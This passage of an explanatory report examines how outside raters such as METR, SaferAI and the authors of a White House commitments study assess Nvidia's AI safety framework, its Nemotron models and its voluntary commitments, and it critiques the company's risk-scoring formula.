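# Outside assessments of Nvidia's safety and transparency practices

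## Nvidia's two roles and the bodies that rate AI companies

Nvidia is an American company that sells most of the chips on which AI developers train and run their models. It also trains its own models and gives them away. Since 2023, academics, non-profit groups and a British government institute have graded or compared AI companies on how they handle the dangers of their models and how much they tell the public. Only some of these assessments include Nvidia. Most of their designers had in mind companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, which build very capable models, keep the parameters secret and sell access. Nvidia's grades therefore need more explanation than those companies' grades.

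### What Nvidia sells and what it gives away

Nvidia's data centre business brought in $107.6 billion (93%) of the $115.8 billion in revenue that the company reported for the quarter ended 25 October 2026. Total revenue was roughly double that of a year earlier. The data centre business sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the networking gear that links them, and complete systems that combine the two. GPUs carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs that works as one computer. Nvidia also supplies software, such as NeMo, a set of libraries for preparing data and for training and testing models. NeMo works with other companies' models as well as Nvidia's own.

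According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the largest cloud operators accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's data centre sales. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion. Google's and Microsoft's clouds are among those receiving the new Rubin systems, so two companies that raters grade as AI developers are also Nvidia's customers.

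Nvidia's results don't include its market share. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, called the company dominant in the design of chips for training and running AI, and sales on this scale fit that description. But revenue is a poor measure of market share because it doesn't count the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's position also varies by country. For example, its forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted that these were the first results since the founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. The finance chief, Colette Kress, is filling the post for now.

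AI models are the smaller part of Nvidia's business. Its main family of open-weight models is Nemotron, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page of August 2026, the company also publishes over 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data, the practice tasks on which the models learned by trial and reward, and the recipes for training and testing them. Nvidia's stated reason is that AI agents make thousands of calls to a model over hours of work, most of them routine, so businesses benefit from a cheap, fast model they can run themselves. Nvidia presumably also wants to sell more hardware, since it tunes the models to run on its own. The 50 most popular Nemotron repositories had around 19 million downloads in the 30 days to August 2026.

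The current generation, Nemotron 3, began on 15 December 2025 with Nano, a model of about 32 billion parameters. In 2026 Nvidia released Super, with about 124 billion, in March; Nano Omni, which takes in video and sound, in April; and Ultra, the largest at about 560 billion, in June. It then started a 3.5 series, with a content filter and a speech recogniser in June and a fast model called Lightning on 11 August. On 15 October it released Super VL, which also reads images and was trained on about 26 trillion tokens, according to Dotson (2026) in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. The newest release is Bolt E4B, of 23 October, a small model for voice assistants, game characters and robots. Nvidia built it by further training Gemma 4 E4B, an open model from Google (Nvidia, 2026), so assessing Bolt partly means assessing Google's work.

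Nemotron 4 is not out yet. In August Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, which cited people working on the project. On 1 December Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first member of the family, will arrive in early 2027. 杨 (2026) reported in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model for routing agents' requests, should come in mid-December. Nvidia also releases open models for robots (GR00T), self-driving vehicles (Alpamayo) and biology (CodonFM), though raters of AI companies have mostly looked at general-purpose models.

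Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Hugging Face runs the website where Nvidia and many other developers post their open-weight models, so the purchase would give Nvidia a further role as the host of its rivals' models, as well as the supplier of their chips.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has joined two sets of voluntary commitments on AI safety, and several assessments start from one or the other.

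The White House commitments came first. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made them to the US government in July 2023. On 12 September, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that eight more had joined: Nvidia, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

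The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, hacking and whether a model can copy itself;
2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. to guard unreleased model weights (another word for parameters) against theft;
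4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. to publish the capabilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
7. to do research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

How much of this binds Nvidia depends on a short clause about scope. The July signatories limited their promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that, for Nvidia's group, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. The promises can therefore apply to Nvidia's models even if they are less advanced than OpenAI's. But the wording doesn't specify which model counts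 as the "current" best. If it means Nvidia's best in September 2023, most of the recent Nemotron models are probably covered. If it means the best at the time of each release, Ultra was covered and a small model such as Bolt E4B was not.

Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments about nine months after the first signatories. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, around a summit in the South Korean capital. Nvidia is not on the list in AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex identified them that day as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will find, measure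 and limit catastrophic risks from its models, by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris three days after Nvidia signed.

The Seoul text covers less than the White House one, but in more detail. Signatories promise to assess severe risks before they deploy a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, monitor how close a model is to crossing one, and say what they will do if it reaches or exceeds one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. They also promise to assign responsibility for these commitments within the company and to be open about how they carry them out, except where openness would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

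The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's safety framework, states that the company has no such models under development. If that is right, the only Seoul commitment that has applied to Nvidia is the duty to publish a framework. The same Nemotron model can therefore fall under the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones.

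Neither text mentions selling chips. The White House document recognises that companies' responsibilities differ with their place in the AI industry, but its eight promises all concern models and the systems that use them. Checking whether Nvidia has kept its promises therefore covers only a part of the company that brings in very little of its revenue.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

Some assessors score companies against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with points attached. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also uses a rubric for its AI Safety Index, as does the website AI Lab Watch. The Foundation Model Transparency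 Index, which academic researchers launched in 2023, scores developers on what they disclose.

Descriptive comparisons set companies' documents side by side without grading them. Most come from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered the twelve companies that had published such policies, including Nvidia. Stelling and colleagues also classify work by the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as descriptive comparison. These comparisons can show that a company has a policy on some point, but not whether the policy is any good.

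Trackers of promises look for signs that companies have kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues did this for all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which became the sixteenth in July 2024. Their study overlaps with the scored ratings because it also uses a rubric and produces percentages, but it judges companies by commitments they made themselves. A company can object that it never agreed to the nuclear industry standards that SaferAI draws on, but it is harder for Nvidia to object to a standard that it signed.

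### Four steps, and how each can mislead

All the assessors choose companies and indicators (the individual questions or criteria on which they judge a company) and gather evidence. Those that give scores then add them up.

Raters use different rules to choose which companies to assess. Wang and colleagues included every signatory, so Nvidia was included automatically. SaferAI included companies that had published a safety framework. By METR's count, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by March 2025 and twelve had published a policy. A company that signed but published nothing has no document to score and so can't get a bad mark, while Nvidia can because it published one. A rule based on how capable a company's best models are can exclude Nvidia altogether. Readers cannot tell from a ranking that omits Nvidia whether the company belongs near the top or the bottom.

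Indicators that are sound in general can still fit a particular company badly. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. Three concern the security of model weights, a commitment that Wang and colleagues concede looks inappropriate for signatories that largely do not develop models. Nvidia does develop models, but keeping an open-weight model's weights secret matters only until release. SaferAI's criteria, which come from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, raise a similar difficulty. The safeguards they cover include input and output filters and monitoring of how people use a model, neither of which Nvidia can enforce on a copy running on somebody else's machine. This could mean that the criteria are unfair to open-weight developers, or equally that releasing the weights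 is risky and the low mark is deserved. People in the field disagree about this, which a single percentage does not show.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents, ran a standard query for every indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the pages it returned. They scored an indicator 1 if they found enough documentation and 0 if they did not, so a 0 does not show that the company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. But the promises were public and high-profile, and the researchers think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, partly because each company then controls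 its own score. The search closed almost a year before the first Nemotron 3 model came out, so the study does not show how Nvidia has handled the models it now offers.

SaferAI uses even narrower evidence, because it scores only the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note as limitations that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A careful company can therefore score lower than a careless one if it documents less.

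Adding up the indicators involves a judgement about what matters. The White House commitment on public reporting yields seven of the 30 indicators, while the one on rewarding outsiders who find flaws yields two. A hypothetical company that met only the seven reporting indicators would score 7 out of 30, or 23%, if every indicator counted equally, but 1 out of 8, or 12.5%, if every commitment counted equally. The choice of weighting could matter for a company like Nvidia, which publishes a great deal about its models.

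Mistakes at one step also carry over into the next. If an indicator does not suit a company's business, the company will probably have published nothing on the subject, so the search will find nothing, the indicator will score 0, and the average will fall. The lower average then looks like evidence of neglect, and readers can discover otherwise only by checking the separate indicators. A company excluded by the selection rule receives no score, so readers have nothing to check.

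| Assessment | Nvidia included? |
|---|---|
| SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues | Yes |
| Scores on the White House commitments, by Wang and colleagues | Yes |
| Comparison of frontier safety policies, by METR | Yes |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute (2025) | No |
| AI Lab Watch | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023) | No |

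## Nvidia's frontier risk document and how it compares with others

SaferAI's scores and METR's comparison are both based on the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, a document of about fifteen pages that Simkin and colleagues wrote for Nvidia. They mostly describe a procedure for all of the company's AI products, from object detectors in shops to modules for self-driving cars, and then explain how they would extend it to a frontier model.

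### Sorting products into five categories

The procedure starts with a preliminary assessment while engineers are still designing the product. They rate it from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the product's category. An object detector gets a 1 for its use if it monitors stock in a shop, and a 3 if it recognises surgical instruments. Even the shop detector gets a 5 if it is part of an agent (a program that takes actions) that can act without anyone's approval.

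| Category | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, machine translation | Only answers requests | Engineers record test results |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers record test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers record results and safeguards, with periodic review |
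| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Business unit leader, after a detailed assessment |
| 5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Independent committee, after a detailed assessment |

Simkin and colleagues give Nvidia's own AI ethics committee as their example of an independent committee. They presumably mean independent of the team that built the product. The procedure doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company.

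A general-purpose language model such as Nemotron 3 Ultra is hard to categorize. Its lack of a particular industry rates a 1, and its text generation rates a 2. Its wide variety of capabilities rates a 4 if Nvidia considers them "distinct" and a 5 if it considers them "undefined". Simkin and colleagues treat category 5 as the frontier category, but none of its criteria compare a model with its rivals, so a fairly ordinary chatbot could fit the wording. The choice between "distinct" and "undefined" can therefore determine whether a committee or a business unit leader approves the release. The autonomy rating doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because customers build the agents in which Nemotron runs and decide how much freedom to give them.

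Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple sorting method has reliability problems, but they still consider it a better guide to risk than training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Ordinary safeguards do not lower a product's category. A vision module for a self-driving car stays in category 3 however accurate it is. But Nvidia can lower a model's category by restricting its use. It can move a category 5 model to category 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and using technical means to confine it to those conditions. The decision to release it then passes from the committee to the leader of a business unit, who may have commercial reasons to approve it. This option also works poorly for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can often remove the restriction.

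### The detailed assessment and its formula

In the detailed assessment, engineers describe the product and the conditions it is meant for, list the hazards, score each one, choose safeguards and then score the remaining risk. For this, Nvidia keeps a repository of known hazards compiled from sources such as public databases of AI incidents. Engineers repeat the assessment if, for example, operating conditions change or a severe hazard occurs. They record the results in the model card, the information sheet that Nvidia publishes with a model.

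The score for each hazard comes from this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency takes a value of 1 (very low probability), 2 (low), 3 (medium) or 4 (high). The other factors each take one of three values, and a higher value is always worse:

| Factor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
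| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

Each bracket adds up to between 1 and 4, so the score can range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

Suppose a model can write attack code for a known flaw in popular software. An assessor might reasonably rate this as medium probability (3), intermittent (1), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score would be 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 18. If a filter on users' requests cut the probability to low (2), the remaining risk would be 2 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 12.

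If a model could help someone create a pathogen and start a pandemic, an assessor might choose very low probability (1), permanent (2), gradual (0.5), latent (2) and random (2), for a score of 1 × 2.5 × 4 = 10. The pandemic then ranks below the attack code, even after the filter, because the formula measures severity by how long a hazard lasts and how fast it arrives. It has no term for how many people suffer or how badly. A hazard of very low probability can score at most 16 out of 64, however many people it would kill.

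The narrow frequency scale partly compensates for this, because a hazard with a high probability counts only four times as much as one with a very low probability, while the true ratio may be in the thousands. But the correction is crude, and it doesn't distinguish a hazard that would kill ten people from one that would kill ten million. That omission is a serious fault in a policy on catastrophic risk, though it may matter little for a stock-counting camera.

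Simkin and colleagues write that the exact score of a single risk gives little insight, but that the scores are useful for comparing models and kinds of risk. The missing term makes comparisons between kinds of risk the least reliable. They also don't give a score above which Nvidia would refuse to release a product. They link each product's category to a "maximum permissible harm" but give no figure for it.

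### The disinformation example

The document gives one example of a scored hazard, in a table that Simkin and colleagues label a template. In the example, hostile prompts induce a model to produce disinformation, with an initial risk of 49. Nvidia then blocks toxic prompts to reduce the likelihood, limits the rate of requests to slow the onset, and adds an invisible watermark to make the output easier to detect, which leaves a risk of 5. The table gives only these totals, not the values of the separate factors.

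The formula cannot produce 49. Each bracket adds two numbers chosen from 0.5, 1 and 2, so it can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 3 or less, the score cannot exceed 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With a frequency of 4, the two brackets would have to multiply to 12.25. The nearest possible product is 12, which also gives 48, and the next possible score is 64. The number may be left over from an older scale with intermediate values, since 12.25 is 3.5 × 3.5, or it may not have been calculated at all, but these are guesses.

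A score of 5 is possible, but only if the prompt filter works extremely well. Take 48 as the starting point and let the safeguards change only the three factors that the table assigns to them. Every route to 5 then requires the frequency to fall from 4 to 1, in other words from a high probability to a very low one. For example:

- before the safeguards, 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48;
- after the safeguards, 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5.

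Elsewhere Simkin and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards in case one fails, which fits poorly with expecting so much from a single filter.

The example also assumes that Nvidia runs the model itself. For a downloaded copy without the prompt filter or the rate limit, the remaining risk in the calculation above is 4 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 30 instead of 5. If users can also switch off the watermark, the remaining risk returns to 48. Simkin and colleagues concede that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download, but they do not score the hosted and downloaded versions separately.

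The only scored example in Nvidia's policy contains an impossible number, which suggests that few people checked the policy closely before Nvidia published it. Nvidia's engineers may well do better in their internal assessments.

### Frontier hazards and promises

Simkin and colleagues name four hazards that frontier models may bring: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale. They don't include loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. They also don't include models that automate AI research and so speed up the development of other dangerous systems.

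These omissions are unusual. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most published frameworks focus on those areas, and only a minority address others such as discrimination at scale. METR lists the threats covered in twelve companies' frameworks. Eight of the companies cover loss of control, misalignment, advanced autonomy or automated AI research in some form. The other four are Meta, G42 (an Abu Dhabi technology company), Cohere and Nvidia. However, Nvidia covers manipulation, which only Google DeepMind also covers, and discrimination, which only Cohere also covers.

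Nvidia's procedure does cover autonomy, but as a product feature, based on whether the agent needs approval before it acts. Simkin and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, restricting a model's ability to set its own sub-goals, carry out long tasks, call other software or browse the web. Nvidia promotes Nemotron for agents that do many of these things, so applying that safeguard would remove much of the reason to use the model.

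Nvidia promises that if a model shows frontier capabilities before release, it will apply rigorous security and "initially" restrict access to the weights to essential staff. It also promises to limit how freely users of NeMo Customizer, its own retraining tool, can retrain frontier models without safeguards. These promises offer limited protection because Nvidia gives its models away. Simkin and colleagues don't explain what would end the initial restriction, and once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model with other software.

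Nvidia's frontier risk document also describes some emergency measures. The company could warn other developers through its security bulletin, return to an earlier version of a model or, as a last resort, consider withdrawing or deleting it. None of these measures would remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Nvidia also needs to recognise frontier capabilities when they appear. Simkin and colleagues say that few public benchmarks measure frontier risks directly. One they name is WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge. For other hazards, they propose adapting tests made for different purposes. MBPP, a set of programming exercises, would need changes before it could measure a model's ability to write malicious code, and MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, might show whether a model can generate toxic compounds. They do not specify what result on any test would count as a warning.

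People who deliberately attack the model are meant to find what benchmarks miss. Nvidia also gives top priority before release to running Garak, an open-source scanner that tries known attacks on language models. Garak can show how vulnerable a model is to these attacks, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help an attacker who had trained it never to refuse.

### "Not currently under development"

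Much of this applies only if Nvidia has a frontier model, and Simkin and colleagues write that such models are "not currently under development at NVIDIA". They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of undefined tasks and "exceeds" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that only matches the best existing one, which makes it easier for Nvidia to say that it isn't developing a frontier model.

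The Seoul definition also includes models that match the most advanced ones. Nvidia could therefore build a model that falls under the Seoul commitments but not under the frontier provisions of its own safety framework. Determining whether any Nemotron model meets either definition requires evidence about its capabilities beyond the company's own statements.

The current version of the document took effect in August 2025, four months before the first Nemotron 3 model was released. Nvidia appears not to have published a newer version by early December 2026. Simkin and colleagues promise regular reviews and updates but do not say how often.

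In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, to advance "open, frontier-level foundation models". On 1 December, Nvidia promised "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super on tasks such as coding and office work. These later announcements do not prove the August 2025 statement wrong, because advertisers use "frontier" loosely and a smaller model can match the best on some tasks without matching it overall. But they make it odd that Nvidia has neither repeated nor withdrawn the statement.

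Nvidia has published newer work on risk in separate documents. According to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance in October on the risks to businesses of deploying open-weight models, along with tests to measure those risks. Scale AI is a partner that trains Nemotron models to be safer, so it is not neutral. In December Nvidia also announced Model Risk Bench, a framework to help businesses assess and address the risks of models. These publications may be more useful to customers than the 2025 document, but guidance for businesses that deploy models does not commit Nvidia to withholding a model.

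### METR's comparison of twelve frameworks

METR checks each framework for nine common elements. In the newest edition of this review, published on 9 December 2025, METR found five of the nine in Nvidia's text, up from three in the March 2025 edition.

| Element | Companies that have it, of 12 (December 2025) | Nvidia, March 2025 | Nvidia, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 | No | No |
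| Security of model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No | Yes |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | No | No |
| Accountability | 12 | No | Yes |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes |

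METR quotes the text behind each finding, and some of the passages from Nvidia give little detail. For example, METR counts both Nvidia and Microsoft as having the element on halting development. Its evidence for Nvidia is a mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but Nvidia does not indicate what would make a pause necessary. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can.

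METR does not credit Nvidia with conditions for halting deployment. However, Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia's risk teams have the authority to intervene in launch decisions. This statement is about as specific as the sentence on pausing development, so a reader who accepted that sentence as a condition for halting development might also have accepted this one as a condition for halting deployment.

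Nvidia's most important gap is probably in how it tests models. Testers can badly underestimate a model if they don't try to bring out its full capabilities, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. METR points out that this matters especially when users can retrain the model themselves, as they can with any open-weight model. OpenAI's framework includes such retraining in its tests if OpenAI intends to release the weights, but Nvidia's framework has no equivalent.

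METR notes that safeguards on deployed models work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Its entry for Nvidia's safeguards relies on the promise about NeMo Customizer, which does not cover anyone who retrains a downloaded model with different software.

Nvidia's rise from three elements to five may reflect an improved policy, a more generous reading by METR, or both. The current text dates from August 2025, after METR published its March edition, so Nvidia may have added the relevant passages. But METR seems to have read Cohere's framework more generously over the same period. In December it credited Cohere with safeguards on deployed models, which it had not done in March, although it was still quoting the first published version of Cohere's framework.

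Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements in METR's comparison, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver have five, and Cohere has four. METR doesn't add up the elements or rank the companies, and describes its comparison as "descriptive, not prescriptive". It originally drew the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a total would partly measure how closely the other companies had followed these three developers, which keep the weights of their best models private.

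The comparison reveals gaps more reliably than strengths. METR can count an element as present because of one vague sentence, but it generally marks an element absent only when it finds nothing suitable in the whole document. Nvidia's lack of capability thresholds is a real difference from the nine companies that have them, and it is consistent with the formula and the list of tests.

Some companies without frontier models have set such thresholds, though Nvidia could argue that a company at that stage doesn't need them yet. Magic, another Seoul signatory, committed to introducing a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. G42 uses public benchmarks to compare its models with outside models that evaluators have already found to be below a dangerous level. If G42's model scores lower, the company presumes that it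 is below that level too. Otherwise, it investigates further. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that collects the published frameworks, includes an example framework for "Pre-Frontier AI". Nvidia could adopt a rule like G42's without conceding that any of its current models is at the frontier.

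## SaferAI's score for Nvidia's safety framework

SaferAI grades how fully a company describes each element of its safety framework, whereas METR only records whether the element is present. SaferAI gives Nvidia's framework 16%. The median for the twelve companies is 18%, and Anthropic has the highest score, 34%.

### How SaferAI marks a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took the 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* from a paper that three of them had co-written. Low scores are normal on this benchmark, which they call aspirational because the high-risk industries it draws on had decades to develop their practices.

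The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company would accept, and which measurements would show that a model had reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
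- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object and who checks.

Marks run from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% for not mentioning a topic, 10% for a bare mention and 50% for a decent description with important gaps. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher marked the first three groups and another marked governance, and then two colleagues reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for every mark, with the passages it relied on and a suggested improvement, so readers can check each part of Nvidia's score.

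Mistral AI, a member of Nvidia's coalition on open models, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework, so it has no score to compare with Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's result

| Group | Nvidia | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
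| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The overall score is the average of the four group scores. The rounded group scores give (14 + 11 + 14 + 23) / 4 = 15.5, and calculating from the individual marks gives 15.8. Both round to 16%.

Nvidia ties with xAI for eighth place. It scores above the median only on governance, where it ranks fifth, ahead of Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%). On risk analysis, only Naver and Cohere score lower.

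The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get by combining the best text from any of the twelve companies on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that higher scores are possible now, without new research, but they concede that a practice that works for one company may not work for another. Their discussion section also gives a lower ceiling, 51%, which seems to be a mistake. The risk analysis figure there is 28%, the best single company's score, instead of the 39% from combining the best texts. The average of 47, 28, 54 and 75 is 51, but with 39 in place of 28 it is 54.

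### How SaferAI read Nvidia's text

Nvidia scored 75% for risk culture, the highest of the twelve companies. Eight of the others scored 10% or less. Nvidia earned the mark for a passage about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, and for safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early signs of risk. But risk culture counts for less than 1% of the total, so the mark adds only 0.6 points to Nvidia's score.

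SaferAI also gives Nvidia credit for the same few sentences elsewhere. It gives 50% for having people who can challenge management, based on the interviews. For a sentence about "separate teams tasked with risk management", it gives 50% for clear ownership of risks and another 50% for a central risk function, although it notes that Nvidia does not name the owners or describe the teams' roles. The safety drills contribute to a 75% mark for handling incidents, again the highest of the twelve. Together with risk culture, these marks account for almost 14 of Nvidia's 23 points on governance.

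SaferAI's mark for incidents looks generous. Most of the passage describes what good protocols can achieve in general, and Nvidia says only that the drills are regular, without giving a schedule. SaferAI's own rule is to give such language a lower mark than a firm commitment.

Nvidia did moderately well on containment, the security that keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, with a score of 30%. It got 50% for defining its measures, which include isolated storage for the weights, lists of permitted software and programmes against insider threats. SaferAI withheld the other half because Nvidia calls the isolation "extreme" and the insider programmes "advanced" without giving technical details. Nvidia got 0% for proof that the measures would be enough. Definition counts for 60% of the containment score and proof for 40%. Amazon has the highest containment score, 74%, because it gives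 nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. Containment counts for the same share of every company's score, although Nvidia intends to publish its models' weights.

SaferAI gave Nvidia 10% for describing risk thresholds in words and 0% for expressing them in numbers, because Nvidia's framework names tests but no result that would trigger action. The company's procedure already scores each hazard before and after safeguards, so SaferAI suggests it could simply state the highest post-safeguard score it would accept.

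Such a limit would probably improve Nvidia's score without making the policy much safer. Because Nvidia's formula leaves out the number of victims, a limit of 10 would permit the model in the earlier example that could help start a pandemic but forbid the one that wrote attack code, even with its filter. SaferAI adds, however, that a better limit would state the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

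SaferAI gave Nvidia 25% for its policy on pausing, and no company got more than 50%. The score is based on the vague phrase about pausing that METR also cited, and on Nvidia's option of withdrawing a model as a last resort. SaferAI wants Nvidia to specify in advance what would trigger either step.

Nvidia did worst on independent checks. It got 0% for internal audit, external audit, a board committee on risk, and any other body that oversees the company's decisions. Those four criteria carry 10% of the total score. Nine criteria, spread over three of the four groups, cover whether outsiders test, validate or audit some part of the company's work. Nvidia is the only one of the twelve companies that got 0% on all nine. SaferAI considered the scanner Garak, to which outside volunteers contribute, but gave no credit for it because the relevant criterion requires experts who look for new kinds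 of risk.

Some of these gaps are common. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and nine did for a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks since published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It is less common for a company to have no outside check of any kind.

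### Praise and blame for the same formula

In SaferAI's assessment, Stelling and colleagues give Nvidia 0% for its method of risk modelling but 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks. Only Cohere scores higher on prioritisation, and Microsoft scores the same. They also call Nvidia's formula "sophisticated" and commend the company for breaking severity into parts and considering how easily people could detect a hazard.

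The two judgements concern different tasks. Nvidia's formula multiplies an assessor's subjective ratings of a hazard to produce a single number. Risk modelling, as SaferAI uses the term, means working out step by step how the hazard could come about. This includes who would misuse the model, what help it would give them, and what they would still have to do themselves. xAI's framework, for example, lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Without that work, Nvidia's engineers have little basis for choosing a frequency of 1 over a frequency of 3.

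So SaferAI's 0% is fair, but its praise is harder to defend. SaferAI does not mention that the formula has no term for the scale of harm. It asks how Nvidia reached the scores of 49 and 5 in its disinformation example, without noticing that the formula cannot produce 49. SaferAI cites this example under the criterion on whether safeguards keep risk within the company's limits, and gives Nvidia 25% on that criterion.

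SaferAI checks whether a company has a process, not how good the process is. A company could therefore do well on the criterion for thresholds even if its threshold were far too high to catch a dangerous model. Nvidia gets credit simply for having a formula.

### Inconsistent marks

Some of the marks are also inconsistent with each other or with SaferAI's rules:

- **Pausing.** Microsoft got 25%, the same as Nvidia, although its promise to pause is much more specific. xAI got 50% for a promise that SaferAI itself calls heavily hedged.
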